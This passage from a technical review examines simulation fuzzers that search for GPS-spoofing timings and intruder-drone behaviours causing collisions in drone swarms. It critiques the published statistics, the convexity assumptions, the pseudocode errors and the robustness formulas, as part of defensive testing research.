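*P*(A) = 0.05 + 0.85·[*P*(B)·0.6/1.6 + *P*(C)/3]

*P*(B) = 0.05 + 0.85·[*P*(A)·0.6/1.4 + *P*(C)/3]

*P*(C) = 0.05 + 0.85·[*P*(A)·0.8/1.4 + *P*(B)·1/1.6 + *P*(C)/3]

Solving these, and the matching equations for the reversed arrows, gives:

| Drone | Clearance | Score as target | Score as victim |
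|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 m | 0.267 | 0.474 |
| B | 3 m | 0.277 | 0.476 |
| C | 4 m | 0.456 | 0.050 |

B has the smallest clearance, so it is the first victim. Its sum is 0.74 with target A and 0.93 with target C, so the first seed has C as the target, B as the victim and an offset to the right. C has the next smallest clearance, but this offset does not endanger it. For victim A, the sum is 0.75 with target B and 0.93 with target C, so C is again the target.

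The victim's own score appears in every sum for that victim, so it cannot change which target ranks first. If Yao and colleagues mean a plain sum, the reversed graph does not affect the choice of target, and one drone becomes the target for every victim except itself. The seed list stays short, but the fuzzer may never test a target that would be dangerous to one particular victim.

### How it searches for the timing

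For each seed, the fuzzer looks for a start time *t*ₛ and a duration Δ*t* that make the victim's clearance *f*(*t*ₛ, Δ*t*) as small as possible. The spoofing has to end before the mission does. The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes both numbers in the direction that reduces *f* fastest:

*t*ₛ ← max(*t*ₛ − λ·∂*f*/∂*t*ₛ, 0)

Δ*t* ← max(Δ*t* − λ·∂*f*/∂Δ*t*, 0)

The learning rate λ sets the size of the steps, and the maximum keeps both times from becoming negative. When a collision occurs, the fuzzer reports the seed and the timing. If it finds no collision within 20 iterations, it moves on to the next seed.

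The choice of λ can decide whether the search succeeds. Suppose the start time is fixed and a victim would normally pass 4 metres from the obstacle. Each second of spoofing shifts its path by 0.5 metres, first towards the obstacle and then past it, so the clearance is |4 − 0.5·Δ*t*|. If a clearance of 0.5 metres or less counts as a collision, any duration from 7 to 9 seconds causes one. Starting from a duration of 1 second:

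| λ | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 s | Would need 24 steps, more than the limit of 20 |
| 2 | 1 s | Collision after 6 steps |
| 10 | 5 s | Alternates between 6 and 11 s and never finds the collision |

Yao and colleagues do not give the value they used.

The search also needs the two derivatives, but a simulator has no formula for them. The usual method is to compare flights with slightly different timings, which takes three flights per iteration, one with the current timing and one with each of the two numbers changed slightly. Yao and colleagues count an iteration as 120 seconds, the length of a single flight, and do not explain how they obtain the derivatives, so the real running time may be longer than their figures indicate.

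### The missions and the results

Yao and colleagues tested swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones with offsets of 5 and 10 metres, flying 100 missions for each of the six combinations. In each mission, the drones start at random positions within a range of 50 metres and fly to a destination 233.5 metres away, past one obstacle roughly halfway. Yao and colleagues later used the same missions to test SwarmFuzzBinary on the flocking algorithm.

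Each simulated drone is a quadcopter weighing 0.296 kilograms. Its GPS reading updates 100 times a second, and during spoofing the software adds the offset to each of the target drone's readings. The fuzzer succeeds on a mission if it finds at least one case in which a victim drone hits the obstacle. Yao and colleagues simulated every such case again and found that all of them were genuine.

| Drones | Offset | Success rate | Mean iterations |
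|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 m | 21% | 6.33 |
| 5 | 10 m | 49% | 6.93 |
| 10 | 5 m | 36% | 9.3 |
| 10 | 10 m | 59% | 9.91 |
| 15 | 5 m | 54% | 12.65 |
| 15 | 10 m | 74% | 13.47 |

The mean success rate, which weights the six settings equally, is 48.8%, and it would have been different with other settings. With 100 missions per setting, each rate is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points either way. Taken alone, the rise from 49% to 59% could be chance, but success increased with the number of drones at both offsets. At two minutes per iteration, the searches took between 13 and 27 minutes on average.

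Across all settings, the spoofing that caused a collision started 6.91 seconds into the flight on average and lasted 10.33 seconds, so it typically ended about 17 seconds into the flight. At roughly 2 m/s, the swarm needs about a minute to fly half the route, although drones that start further forward reach that point sooner. The long gap between spoofing and collision in the documented five-drone mission was therefore probably not unusual. These averages suggest that the false position often caused collisions by rearranging the swarm early in the flight.

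Yao and colleagues chose SwarmLab partly because they consider its drone dynamics accurate. But Lee, Lee and Kim write in *SwarmBox* (2026) that simulators of this type often use simplified physics and offer no easy way to run the same code on real drones. When they tried to reproduce the original flocking algorithm, they found its code spread over two unmaintained repositories and tied to an outdated simulator. This makes it hard to check whether the version that flew on 30 real drones has the same vulnerabilities as SwarmLab's version.

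### What the graph and the gradients contribute

To find out which parts of the fuzzer matter, Yao and colleagues compared it with three simpler versions in one setting, with five drones and a 10-metre offset.

| Version | Choice of drones | Choice of timing | Success rate | Mean iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwarmFuzzGraph | Graph | Gradient descent | 49% | 6.93 |
| Without gradients | Graph | Random | 12% | 19.85 |
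| Without the graph | Random | Gradient descent | 5% | 6.75 |
| Random | Random | Random | 8% | 19.52 |

The two parts work much better together than separately. Gradient descent with randomly chosen drones did no better than random fuzzing, since the difference between 5% and 8% is well within chance. We would expect this if most pairs of drones cannot produce a collision with any timing. Choosing the drones well but the timing randomly helped only slightly, which suggests that only a narrow range of timings causes a collision.

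The fuzzer's success rate in the table is 49%, about six times the 8% for random fuzzing. The factor of ten in the 2023 abstract is wrong for this comparison and comes from the one with the version that lacks the graph. The body of the paper and the conference slides by Yao and colleagues have the correct figures, but the same error appears in the abstract of Yao's 2023 thesis. Random fuzzing succeeded only eight times, so even the factor of six is imprecise. If the two sets of missions are independent samples, its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 12.

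The claim of a threefold saving in time also needs care. The two versions with random timing average almost 20 iterations, the limit, so their averages evidently include failed searches. The version without the graph averages only 6.75 iterations even though it failed in 95 of 100 missions. If Yao and colleagues counted iterations the same way for every version, gradient descent in the version without the graph must usually have stopped early without finding anything, so a low average does not necessarily mean that a version finds vulnerabilities quickly.

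The 5% is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 poster, in which a gradient search without a graph succeeded in roughly 56% of missions, also with five drones and a 10-metre offset. The missions may have differed, but the more likely reason is how each program chose its drones. If the 2022 program tried many pairs in each mission, it could have found the dangerous ones without ranking them. A comparison with a version that tries every pair would have shown how much the graph adds.

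### Is the clearance function convex?

Yao and colleagues justify gradient descent by stating that *f* is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Such a function has no shallow dips where a search could get stuck before reaching the lowest point.

The evidence for convexity is a sketch of how one victim's clearance falls and then rises as the spoofing lasts longer. Falling and then rising is a weaker property than convexity. The sketch also leaves out the start time and how it interacts with duration.

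If spoofing can reduce the clearance at all, *f* cannot be convex over the whole range of timings. Suppose that 10 seconds of spoofing, started at a certain time, brings the victim closer to the obstacle. If the spoofing instead starts after the victim has passed the obstacle, it no longer affects the clearance, so *f* stays at its normal value for all later start times. But a convex function that has risen from a lower value must keep rising, so it cannot level off. Because the obstacle is about halfway along the route, nearly half of all possible start times lie on the level part. Both derivatives are zero there, so a search that begins there never moves.

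Gradient descent can still work without convexity, but only if the clearance keeps falling from the starting point until there is a collision. The steps must also be small enough not to jump over the collision and large enough to reach it within 20 iterations. The successful start times were mostly early in the flight, well away from the level part. In 2026, Yao and colleagues also suggested that *f* has a plateau of global minima under the flocking algorithm, meaning that a range of timings leads to a collision. A wide plateau would make the search easier, but it would also make random timing's poor results in 2023 surprising.

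When these conditions fail, the fuzzer misses a vulnerability. It cannot report a false one, because it reports only collisions that happened in the simulator. The success rates are therefore lower bounds on the share of vulnerable missions. Yao and colleagues nevertheless treat a mission as resilient if the search finds nothing, even though the search may have missed a vulnerability. For 15 drones and a 5-metre offset, SwarmFuzzBinary later found vulnerabilities in 83% of missions, compared with 54% for SwarmFuzzGraph.

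### Swarm size and density

Yao and colleagues conclude that larger swarms are more vulnerable for a given offset, and they attribute the higher success rates to density. All the swarms start within the same 50-metre range, so a swarm of 15 drones is about three times as dense as a swarm of five. With more drones in the same space, some pass closer to the obstacle. The clearance was at most 4 metres in 20% of missions with five drones, 65% with ten and 98% with 15.

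Adding drones would raise this share by itself, because each one is another chance for a close pass. If the drones flew independently, the 20% for five drones would imply 36% for ten and 49% for 15. The actual shares are much higher, so crowding probably also brings individual drones closer to the obstacle.

One false position report can also influence more drones directly in a denser swarm. As Soria and colleagues point out, a drone that treats every other drone within a fixed radius as a neighbour has more neighbours when the swarm is denser.

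Among missions with similar clearance, the fuzzer succeeded less often against larger swarms. With five drones and a 5-metre offset, it caused a collision in every mission with a clearance below 3 metres. The 2022 poster reports success rates above 80% for clearances below 4 metres. With 15 drones, 98 of the 100 missions had a clearance of at most 4 metres, but the fuzzer succeeded in only 54 missions, so its success rate for those clearances was at most 55%.

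One possible reason is that a drone in a larger swarm responds to more correct positions, so a single false one has less weight. In the simple model of a settled formation, a 5-metre offset shifts the other drones by 1 metre in a swarm of five, but by only 0.33 metres in a swarm of 15. SwarmFuzzGraph may also miss more vulnerabilities in larger swarms. These misses seem to account for much of the difference, since SwarmFuzzBinary achieved 83% in the same setting.

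The experiments therefore show that crowded swarms are more vulnerable, but they do not isolate the effect of size. That would require giving 15 drones three times the starting area used for five, or comparing missions with equal clearance. Designers can still measure clearance in a single simulated flight without spoofing and use it to decide which missions to fuzz first, or to change a route that passes too close to an obstacle.

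### No vulnerabilities found in the potential-field algorithm

In 2023, Yao and colleagues expected SwarmFuzzGraph to work with other distributed control algorithms because it relies only on general goals and the geometry of collisions. When they tried it on the potential-field algorithm, it found no vulnerabilities. SwarmFuzzBinary later had a mean success rate of 86.5% with the same algorithm, so SwarmFuzzGraph had missed vulnerabilities that were there.

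Yao and colleagues give two reasons. First, the graph may misrepresent which drones influence each other in a different swarm, so most of the seeds could not lead to a collision. Second, gradient descent can overshoot unless someone tunes the learning rate for each new function. They did not test these explanations separately.

The formulas of the two algorithms support the first explanation. The cosine weight is based on the assumption that a greater change in distance has a greater effect on the victim. In the potential-field algorithm, the pull levels off with distance and disappears beyond the interaction range. Two drones flying side by side but outside that range would have the highest possible weight even though they have no influence on each other.

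The missions differed as well. For the potential-field algorithm, Yao and colleagues placed 14 obstacles 50 metres apart in a 300-by-300-metre area. This makes it harder to say which drone an offset endangers than with a single obstacle, because a drone that moves away from one obstacle may be moving towards another.

The fuzzer may also have failed for a simpler reason. The collisions that SwarmFuzzBinary found in the potential-field algorithm were between two victim drones. SwarmFuzzGraph draws its arrows according to the distance from an obstacle and minimises that same distance, so its search did not target collisions between drones.

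## Simulation experiments: a fuzzer based on binary search

Like SwarmFuzzGraph, SwarmFuzzBinary first chooses seeds and then searches for a spoofing time that makes the victim drone collide. Yao and colleagues replaced the graph and gradient descent used in these stages because they blamed both for SwarmFuzzGraph's failure on the potential-field algorithm.

SwarmFuzzBinary spoofs each drone in the simulator and observes how the others react, instead of predicting which drones influence each other. Its timing search has no learning rate to tune.

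### Choosing seeds by the side of passing

The fuzzer first runs the mission without spoofing and records on which side each drone passes the object it might hit. It then runs the mission twice more with the GPS position of one drone, the target, offset from start to finish, once to the right and once to the left. It keeps a combination of target, victim and direction as a seed only if the victim drone now passes the object on the other side.

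To record the side, the clearance can be given a sign, positive if the victim passes on the right of the object and negative if it passes on the left. Yao and colleagues assume that this signed clearance moves in only one direction as the spoofing lasts longer. If it is −3 metres without spoofing and +12 metres with spoofing throughout, it must be zero for some duration in between, which means a collision. An unsigned clearance of 2 metres could mean that the spoofing was too short or too long, but the sign shows which. If the victim still passes on its original side, the spoofing needs to last longer.

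The object can be an obstacle or another drone. With a single obstacle, no choice is needed, but the missions for the potential-field algorithm have 14 obstacles and several other drones. In the published pseudocode, the function that checks the side takes only the target and the victim as inputs, so it is unclear how the program selects the object to check.

Flying every combination separately would take 40 flights for five drones, 180 for ten and 420 for 15. But one flight with a single spoofed drone shows how all the others react, so two flights per target drone are enough. That makes 30 flights for a swarm of 15, or one hour at two minutes each.

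### Halving the duration

For each seed, SwarmFuzzBinary starts the spoofing at 0 seconds and varies only its duration. Yao and colleagues chose this start so that an attacker would not need to track the swarm during the flight. The fuzzer tests the midpoint of the range of possible durations. If the victim collides, the search ends. If the victim passes on its original side, the spoofing was too short and the fuzzer keeps the upper half of the range. If it passes on the other side, the fuzzer keeps the lower half.

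This example of the search uses invented numbers. A victim drone normally passes 3 metres to the left of an obstacle at 60 seconds. Each second of spoofing before then moves its path 0.25 metres to the right, and later spoofing has no effect. The drone's radius is 0.15 metres, so a clearance of 0.15 metres or less counts as a collision.

| Flight | Range of durations | Duration tested | Signed clearance | Next step |
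|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–120 s | 60 s | +12.00 m | Shorten |
| 2 | 0–60 s | 30 s | +4.50 m | Shorten |
| 3 | 0–30 s | 15 s | +0.75 m | Shorten |
| 4 | 0–15 s | 7.5 s | −1.13 m | Lengthen |
| 5 | 7.5–15 s | 11.25 s | −0.19 m | Lengthen |
| 6 | 11.25–15 s | 13.13 s | +0.28 m | Shorten |
| 7 | 11.25–13.13 s | 12.19 s | +0.05 m | Collision |

In this example, any duration from 11.4 to 12.6 seconds causes a collision. Finding a window of that width takes at most seven flights, because a seventh halving would leave a range of less than 1 second, which is too short to contain the window. A window a tenth as wide would take at most ten flights.

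### An apparent error in the printed algorithm

The pseudocode Yao and colleagues published in 2026 would not complete this search. After each flight, it compares the side on which the victim passed with the side stored for the lower end of the range. If they match, it raises the lower end to the duration just tested. The stored side should then stay the same, but the pseudocode reverses it.

After the fourth flight in the table, the printed rule raises the lower end to 7.5 seconds and changes the stored side from left to right. In the fifth flight, the victim passes on the left, which no longer matches the stored side, so the rule lowers the upper end to 11.25 seconds. The remaining range, 7.5 to 11.25 seconds, contains no duration that causes a collision.

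This may be only a misprint. In November 2024, the documentation for Yao and colleagues' public code described only the graph and the gradient search, so it does not show which rule the program followed. If the program had the same error, the fuzzer would have missed collisions but, like SwarmFuzzGraph, not reported false ones, so the true success rates would be higher than the published ones.

### Success rates

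Yao and colleagues flew 100 missions for each combination of algorithm, swarm size and offset. The table shows the success rates next to those of SwarmFuzzGraph:

| Drones | Offset | SwarmFuzzGraph, flocking | SwarmFuzzBinary, flocking | SwarmFuzzBinary, potential field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 m | 21% | 28% | 61% |
| 5 | 10 m | 49% | 49% | 75% |
| 10 | 5 m | 36% | 42% | 87% |
| 10 | 10 m | 59% | 65% | 99% |
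| 15 | 5 m | 54% | 83% | 97% |
| 15 | 10 m | 74% | 94% | 100% |
| Mean | | 48.8% | 60.2% | 86.5% |

For five and ten drones, the two fuzzers may be equally good on the flocking algorithm. In one setting, their success rates are 21% and 28% over 100 missions each. If we treat the two sets of missions as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is −5 to 19 percentage points. The differences in the other three settings with five or ten drones are no clearer. With 15 drones, SwarmFuzzBinary's success rate is higher by 29 and 20 points in the two settings, far more than chance would explain.

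Even 100 successes in 100 missions are compatible with a true rate of about 96%. These intervals account only for chance variation in the random starting positions, not for errors in the simulator or how the results would change on another course.

The fuzzers may have found different vulnerabilities even when their success rates were equal. With five drones and a 10-metre offset, each succeeded in 49 missions. If both were tested on the same 100 missions, together they could have found between 49 vulnerable missions, if their successes overlapped completely, and 98, if they did not overlap at all. Yao and colleagues do not report the overlap.

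Yao and colleagues chose a different mission for each algorithm to suit its purpose. That is reasonable for testing a fuzzer, but it means the potential-field algorithm's higher rate does not show that it is the less safe of the two.

They attribute the difference to the number of possible collisions. In a swarm of five, they count five ways for a drone to hit the single obstacle and ten pairs of drones that could hit each other. But crashes of the target drone do not count as successes, so the real numbers are four and six. The potential-field missions also have 14 obstacles instead of one. Running both algorithms on the same course would separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the mission.

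### Duration, running time and number of vulnerabilities

Spoofing that caused a collision lasted 8 seconds on average under the flocking algorithm and 1.15 seconds under the potential-field algorithm. Yao and colleagues conclude that the potential-field algorithm is more sensitive to small disturbances. The search stops at the first duration it finds that causes a collision, so shorter spoofing might also have worked. Still, about a second of false data was enough to cause a collision in many missions.

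Because the spoofing was so brief, a gust of wind or ordinary GPS noise might disturb the swarm just as much, so some of the 86.5% may not be specific to GPS spoofing. The simulations included no wind or GPS noise, so the absence of collisions in the flights without spoofing does not rule this out.

SwarmFuzzBinary took 4.2 times as long as SwarmFuzzGraph on the flocking algorithm. SwarmFuzzGraph averaged about 10 iterations, so SwarmFuzzBinary probably needed around 40 iterations, or about 80 minutes per mission. SwarmFuzzBinary took a further 2.5 times as long on the potential-field algorithm because more seeds passed the first stage.

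Yao and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to testing every drone pair. Yet flying each pair and direction separately would take 213 flights on average across the three swarm sizes, far more than 40. Either the program used each flight for all victims at once, or the published running time leaves out much of the first stage, and anyone planning to use the method on a large swarm would need to know which.

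SwarmFuzzBinary found about five vulnerabilities per mission under the flocking algorithm and about seven under the potential-field algorithm. It found more in larger swarms and at the larger offset. A designer who changes a route to prevent the first reported collision should run the fuzzer again, because several other combinations of drones may still be dangerous.

### Standstills and crossing paths

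Under the flocking algorithm, the victim drones hit the obstacle, as they had in the tests of SwarmFuzzGraph. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm giving more weight to keeping the formation than to avoiding collisions. The potential-field algorithm has the opposite priority, and its victims hit each other instead. Yao and colleagues describe two ways this happened.

In the first case, a drone gets stuck. The target drone appears to move away, so the algorithm pulls a victim towards it. An obstacle in that direction pushes the victim back, while the surrounding drones keep it from moving sideways. The forces cancel and the victim stops. A second victim, still moving, then flies into it.

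Such traps are a known weakness of potential fields, because a drone stops wherever every small movement would raise the energy, even if its destination is elsewhere. In the slides for a conference talk, Yao (2023) had already sketched a victim drone getting stuck, under the heading of future work on other control algorithms.

In the second type of collision, no drone stops. One victim flies towards the target drone to restore the formation, veers right to avoid an obstacle, and collides with another victim that is exploring the area.

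In both cases, the two drones that collide have correct GPS positions and report them to each other. The algorithm therefore calculates the repulsion between them from accurate data, but the repulsion is too weak or comes too late. In Olfati-Saber's formula, the repulsion between two drones has an upper limit, however close they get. This could explain why a moving drone fails to stop in time, though Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

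A standstill can also do harm without a collision, since a drone that hovers until its battery runs low has failed its mission. Yao and colleagues count standstills as successes for the fuzzer but do not separate them from collisions in the success rates. The search algorithm printed in the paper checks only whether the victim has come within a drone's radius of the object, so it is unclear how the fuzzer detects a standstill.

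### What each stage contributes

Yao and colleagues compared SwarmFuzzBinary with three simpler versions. The first chose both the drones and the timing at random. The second chose the drones at random and used binary search for the timing, and the third used the new seed selection with random timing.

Their account of the results is inconsistent. They write that seed selection with random timing found no vulnerabilities under the flocking algorithm, and then that it performed nearly as well there as the complete fuzzer. They also credit seed selection with raising the success rate 5.4 times, but this figure comes from a comparison with the version that already includes seed selection. They give the time saved over random fuzzing as 3.3 times in one sentence and about five times in another.

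Two mislabelled comparisons would explain all of this. If the version that found nothing used binary search with randomly chosen drones, the 5.4-fold gain does measure the effect of seed selection, as Yao and colleagues intended. The 3.3-fold saving would then come from the comparison with random timing and measure the effect of binary search. If so, success depends mostly on choosing the right drones, and binary search mainly saves time.

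Whether random timing would work nearly as well depends on how wide the range of dangerous durations is. If the fuzzer picks 20 durations at random between 0 and 120 seconds, it has an 18% chance of hitting a 1.2-second window that causes a collision, and an 82% chance of hitting a 10-second one. A mission with several dangerous seeds gives the fuzzer more attempts, so narrower windows would be enough. Such windows would be consistent with the plateau of dangerous timings that Yao and colleagues suggest for the flocking algorithm.

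The comparison with random fuzzing is less certain. In the 2026 results, random fuzzing found nothing under the flocking algorithm, although it had succeeded in 8 of 100 missions in the earlier comparison with SwarmFuzzGraph. Yao and colleagues do not explain the change. They report that SwarmFuzzBinary had, on average, about seven times the success rate of random fuzzing and a fifth of the running time. In the abstract of the 2023 thesis, the figures were five times the success rate and a third of the running time, although SwarmFuzzBinary's own success rates were the same. So either the results for random fuzzing or the way of averaging them must have changed between the two versions.

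### When a change of side does not mean a collision

The search relies on the fact that a quantity changing continuously from negative to positive must pass through zero. If longer spoofing gradually shifts a drone's path from one side of a tower to the other, some spoofing duration must lead the drone into the tower.

Collision avoidance can prevent this gradual shift. If a drone approaches slightly to one side of the tower's centre, collision avoidance pushes it further to that side. So the drone might pass 2 metres to the left of the tower with 12.00 seconds of spoofing, and 2 metres to the right with 12.01 seconds. The simulated GPS updates every 0.01 seconds, so there is no useful duration to test in between.

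A drone heading almost exactly for the centre of the tower may also stop in front of it instead of passing on either side, or fly over the top if it can climb. Its path can also shift abruptly when a small change in position alters which neighbours the algorithm takes into account.

In all these cases, the fuzzer wastes time running flights on a seed that leads to no collision, but it produces no false reports. The search still identifies two almost identical flights in which the drone chooses opposite sides. A designer could examine the moment of that choice to see how much clearance remains.

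### When the same side hides a collision

Discarding a seed because the victim stays on the same side is riskier. The longest spoofing does not necessarily move the victim furthest, but Yao and colleagues treat spoofing throughout the mission as the maximum. They reason that if it does not cause a collision, less spoofing will not cause one either.

If the spoofing lasts for the whole flight, the swarm has time to settle around the false position before reaching the obstacle. In the simple model of a settled formation, a 5-metre offset then leaves the other drones in a swarm of five only 1 metre out of place. If the spoofing is shorter, the swarm may still be rearranging itself at the obstacle, and the effect can be larger, as in the documented five-drone mission, where spoofing reduced clearance by 5.2 metres.

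Suppose a victim normally passes 3 metres to the left of an obstacle. Spoofing throughout the mission makes it pass 2 metres to the left, while 18 seconds of spoofing makes it collide. SwarmFuzzBinary compares only the normal flight with the flight under continuous spoofing. Because the victim passes on the same side in both, SwarmFuzzBinary discards the seed without testing 18 seconds.

Testing a few intermediate durations in the first stage would catch some of these cases. If the program uses each flight for all victims, every extra duration adds ten flights for a swarm of five drones and 30 for a swarm of 15. The designer could then keep any seed for which the side changes or the clearance falls sharply at any tested duration.

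SwarmFuzzGraph could vary when the spoofing began, but SwarmFuzzBinary always starts it at 0 seconds. It therefore also cannot find collisions that require spoofing to start just before the obstacle, whatever the duration.

### What a search that finds nothing shows

Because of these gaps, a mission may still be vulnerable when SwarmFuzzBinary finds nothing, as were many missions that Yao and colleagues would have called resilient based on SwarmFuzzGraph's results. With 15 drones and a 5-metre offset, SwarmFuzzGraph found nothing in 46 missions under the flocking algorithm. If SwarmFuzzBinary was tested on the same missions, at least 29 of those 46 were vulnerable.

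Nobody has measured how many vulnerable missions SwarmFuzzBinary misses. Yao and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they did not know the true number of vulnerabilities, because testing every possible input would take too long. A more limited search is feasible, though. Five drones give ten combinations of target and direction. Testing each combination at 120 durations in one-second steps, with spoofing always starting at 0 seconds, would take 1,200 flights per mission, or 40 hours on one simulator. Doing this for even 20 missions would give a first estimate of the share that the fuzzer misses, although it would overlook windows narrower than a second.

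The overlap between the two fuzzers' results would give an estimate of the total number of vulnerable missions with less computation. Biologists count fish the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If each fuzzer found 49 vulnerable missions, 40 of them in common, the estimated total would be 49 × 49 / 40, or about 60. This assumes that the fuzzers find missions independently of each other. In practice, both probably find the easy cases, such as victims that pass very close to the obstacle, so the true total would be higher.

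Until someone makes such a check, the result of an unsuccessful search is best reported as the number of flights and the offsets, start times and durations they covered. This also lets a second team test the timings that the first left out.

Yao and colleagues expect SwarmFuzzBinary to work with other distributed control algorithms because it doesn't rely on knowledge of any particular one. They had expected the same of SwarmFuzzGraph before it failed on the potential-field algorithm. The two further algorithms they suggest, Adaptive Swarm and Sciadro, also use potential fields, so success with them would be weak evidence that SwarmFuzzBinary works for swarms based on other principles.

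Wind and sensor noise would make the search less reliable. Binary search discards half the range after each flight, so if a gust carries the victim past the obstacle on the wrong side, the fuzzer may discard the half that contains the collision. In the worked example, the window of dangerous durations spans only 0.3 metres of sideways movement. Yao and colleagues propose adding random wind and friction to the simulations. The fuzzer would then have to repeat each flight several times and report how often a given false position causes a collision instead of whether it does.

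## Simulation experiments with intruders, false data and wrong settings

Yao and colleagues developed SwarmFuzzGraph and SwarmFuzzBinary and ran them only in the SwarmLab simulator. Other groups have looked for weaknesses in swarms by flying an intruder drone nearby, falsifying the data that robots exchange, or searching for settings that make a swarm crash without any attacker. If these groups find the same kind of failure in other algorithms, the failure is unlikely to be specific to SwarmLab.

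### Disturbing a swarm with an intruder drone

*SWARMFLAWFINDER*, by Jung, Ahad and colleagues, describes a fuzzer that affects the swarm only through an intruder drone. The intruder sends no false signals and avoids touching anything, but the swarm's drones steer away from it as they would from any other object. Each test combines a starting point outside the range at which the drones react with one of four behaviours: the intruder pushes a drone back against its direction of flight, chases it, flies between two drones, or herds the swarm from its edge. The paper explicitly excludes GPS spoofing.

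A mission fails if it takes more than about twice its usual time, or if a swarm drone hits an obstacle or another swarm drone. Collisions with the intruder do not count. Jung and colleagues ran the fuzzer for 24 hours on each of four open-source algorithms:

| Algorithm | Task | Drones | Failed missions | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm | Fly in formation to a destination | 4 | 1,554 of 1,724 | 20 |
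| SocraticSwarm | Coordinated search | 8 | 755 of 990 | 8 |
| Sciadro | Search for scattered targets | 10 | 287 of 811 | 6 |
| Carnelli's algorithm | Search and rescue | 15 | 2,088 of 2,469 | 8 |

The developers acknowledged all 42 flaws and confirmed 34 of the proposed fixes. The fuzzer keeps returning to places where the intruder has an effect, so the failure rates are not probabilities of a crash in service.

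The four algorithms are also a narrow sample. Jung and colleagues found 46 with published source code, but 20 would not run, and another 22 lacked real cooperation between drones or had no way to add an outside drone. The remaining four are all research code, and Adaptive Swarm comes from a master's thesis.

### Searching for new behaviour

SwarmFlawFinder looks for tests that make the swarm behave in a new way, much as AFL looks for inputs that reach new code. It does not measure how close a drone is to a collision. To recognise new behaviour, it needs a description of behaviour that stays stable when the same mission runs twice, and raw flight paths vary too much for that.

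Jung and colleagues measure how much each object affects a drone's movement, which they call the degree of causal contribution. The simulator computes the drone's next position with all objects present, then recomputes it with each object removed in turn. If removing an intruder changes the next position by 3 centimetres, a tower by 1 centimetre and a neighbouring drone not at all, their contributions are 75%, 25% and 0%. The fuzzer records these shares for every drone throughout the mission.

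After each test, the fuzzer compares the record with those of earlier tests. If the new record differs enough, the fuzzer moves the intruder's starting point slightly and keeps its behaviour. Otherwise, it moves the starting point further and picks another behaviour. To set the threshold, Jung and colleagues flew each unchanged mission 100 times and took the lowest similarity between runs.

Because the measure uses shares, it ignores the size of the effect. Changes of 30 and 10 centimetres give the same 75% and 25% as changes of 3 and 1 centimetres. The fuzzer may therefore treat a gentle swerve and a violent one as the same behaviour, even though the violent one is closer to a crash.

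The guidance still helped SwarmFlawFinder, which caused 4,684 failures and found 42 distinct flaws, while a version without guidance caused 3,556 failures and found 23 flaws. When Jung and colleagues confined the unguided version to the area that SwarmFlawFinder had explored, it found 33, so about half of the advantage in distinct flaws came from knowing where to start the intruder. They attribute the remaining missed flaws to subtle timing, such as an intruder that has to approach from a certain position while the swarm is turning.

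### Searching for a broken rule

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RSFuzz*, guide an intruder by a distance to failure, as PGFuzz does for single vehicles. They write five rules in signal temporal logic, a close relative of PGFuzz's metric temporal logic. Each rule has a margin, which should turn negative once the swarm breaks it:

| Rule | Margin |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from obstacles | Actual distance minus safe distance |
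| Stay within the speed limit | Speed or unused speed, whichever is smaller |
| Stay within the acceleration limit | Limit minus actual acceleration |
| Keep neighbours neither too near nor too far | Gap to the nearer of the two limits |
| Keep approaching the goal | Distance gained since the last interval |

RSFuzz divides each margin by the largest of the five, adds the results for each drone, and averages these sums over the swarm. Zhou and colleagues call this average the swarm's robustness. At each step, the fuzzer samples several positions for the intruder, simulates what the swarm would do next, and chooses the position with the lowest robustness. RSFuzz can therefore respond to the swarm during the flight, whereas SwarmFlawFinder keeps the same intruder behaviour for a whole mission.

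When the margins are added, a comfortable margin on one rule can hide a violation of another. If a drone is too close to an obstacle but well below its speed limit, its total may still be positive. The usual way to combine rules that must all hold is to take the smallest margin.

The printed formulas for the last three rules also appear to be wrong. The acceleration margin is negative when the drone obeys the limit and zero when the drone exceeds it. The neighbour margin takes the larger of the two gaps, so it can never be negative. The goal margin is negative when the swarm is approaching its goal, so a search for low values would favour missions that are going well. These may be misprints. If the program contains the same errors, they make the search less effective but do not create false reports, because RSFuzz detects collisions and delays directly.

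To decide which drone the intruder should approach, RSFuzz draws a graph that connects drones closer than one and a half times their normal spacing or communication range. The weight of each connection is one divided by the distance. It then calculates Katz centrality, a score that is high for drones with close neighbours, especially if those neighbours have high scores themselves:

*x*ᵢ = α·Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ·*x*ⱼ + β

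Here *x*ᵢ is the score of drone *i* and *w*ⱼᵢ the weight of its connection to drone *j*. The constant α sets how much neighbours contribute, and β gives every drone a base score. Suppose three drones fly in a row, 10 metres apart, and only adjacent ones are connected. With α = β = 1, the middle drone scores 1.22 and the outer two 1.12, so the intruder approaches the middle one. Unlike the graph in SwarmFuzzGraph, this one does not represent obstacles or the direction in which a drone would move.

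### An intruder that appears anywhere at once

RSFuzz has two versions. In one, the intruder is a single drone with a maximum speed, so it can move only to positions within its reach. In the other, the intruder can appear instantly anywhere around the drone with the highest score. Zhou and colleagues describe this version as having several intruders, only one of which is active at a time, while the simulator ignores the rest.

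No real aircraft can suddenly appear and vanish, so an object that does resembles a false sensor detection more than a drone. The results of this version show how a swarm reacts to such an object, but not what an intruder could achieve.

Zhou and colleagues compared both versions with SwarmFlawFinder over 2,000 missions for each of three algorithms. The third, Howard's algorithm, flies a formation through a series of destinations. The table gives the number of failed missions:

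| Algorithm | Drones | SwarmFlawFinder | RSFuzz, moving intruder | RSFuzz, jumping intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm | 4 | 1,521 | 1,803 | 1,947 |
| Carnelli's algorithm | 15 | 1,691 | 1,961 | 1,994 |
| Howard's algorithm | 6 | 583 | 1,047 | 1,319 |

Without an intruder, one to three of every 50 missions failed, so the intruder clearly caused most of the failures. The moving intruder also outperformed SwarmFlawFinder on all three algorithms, by far more than chance would explain.

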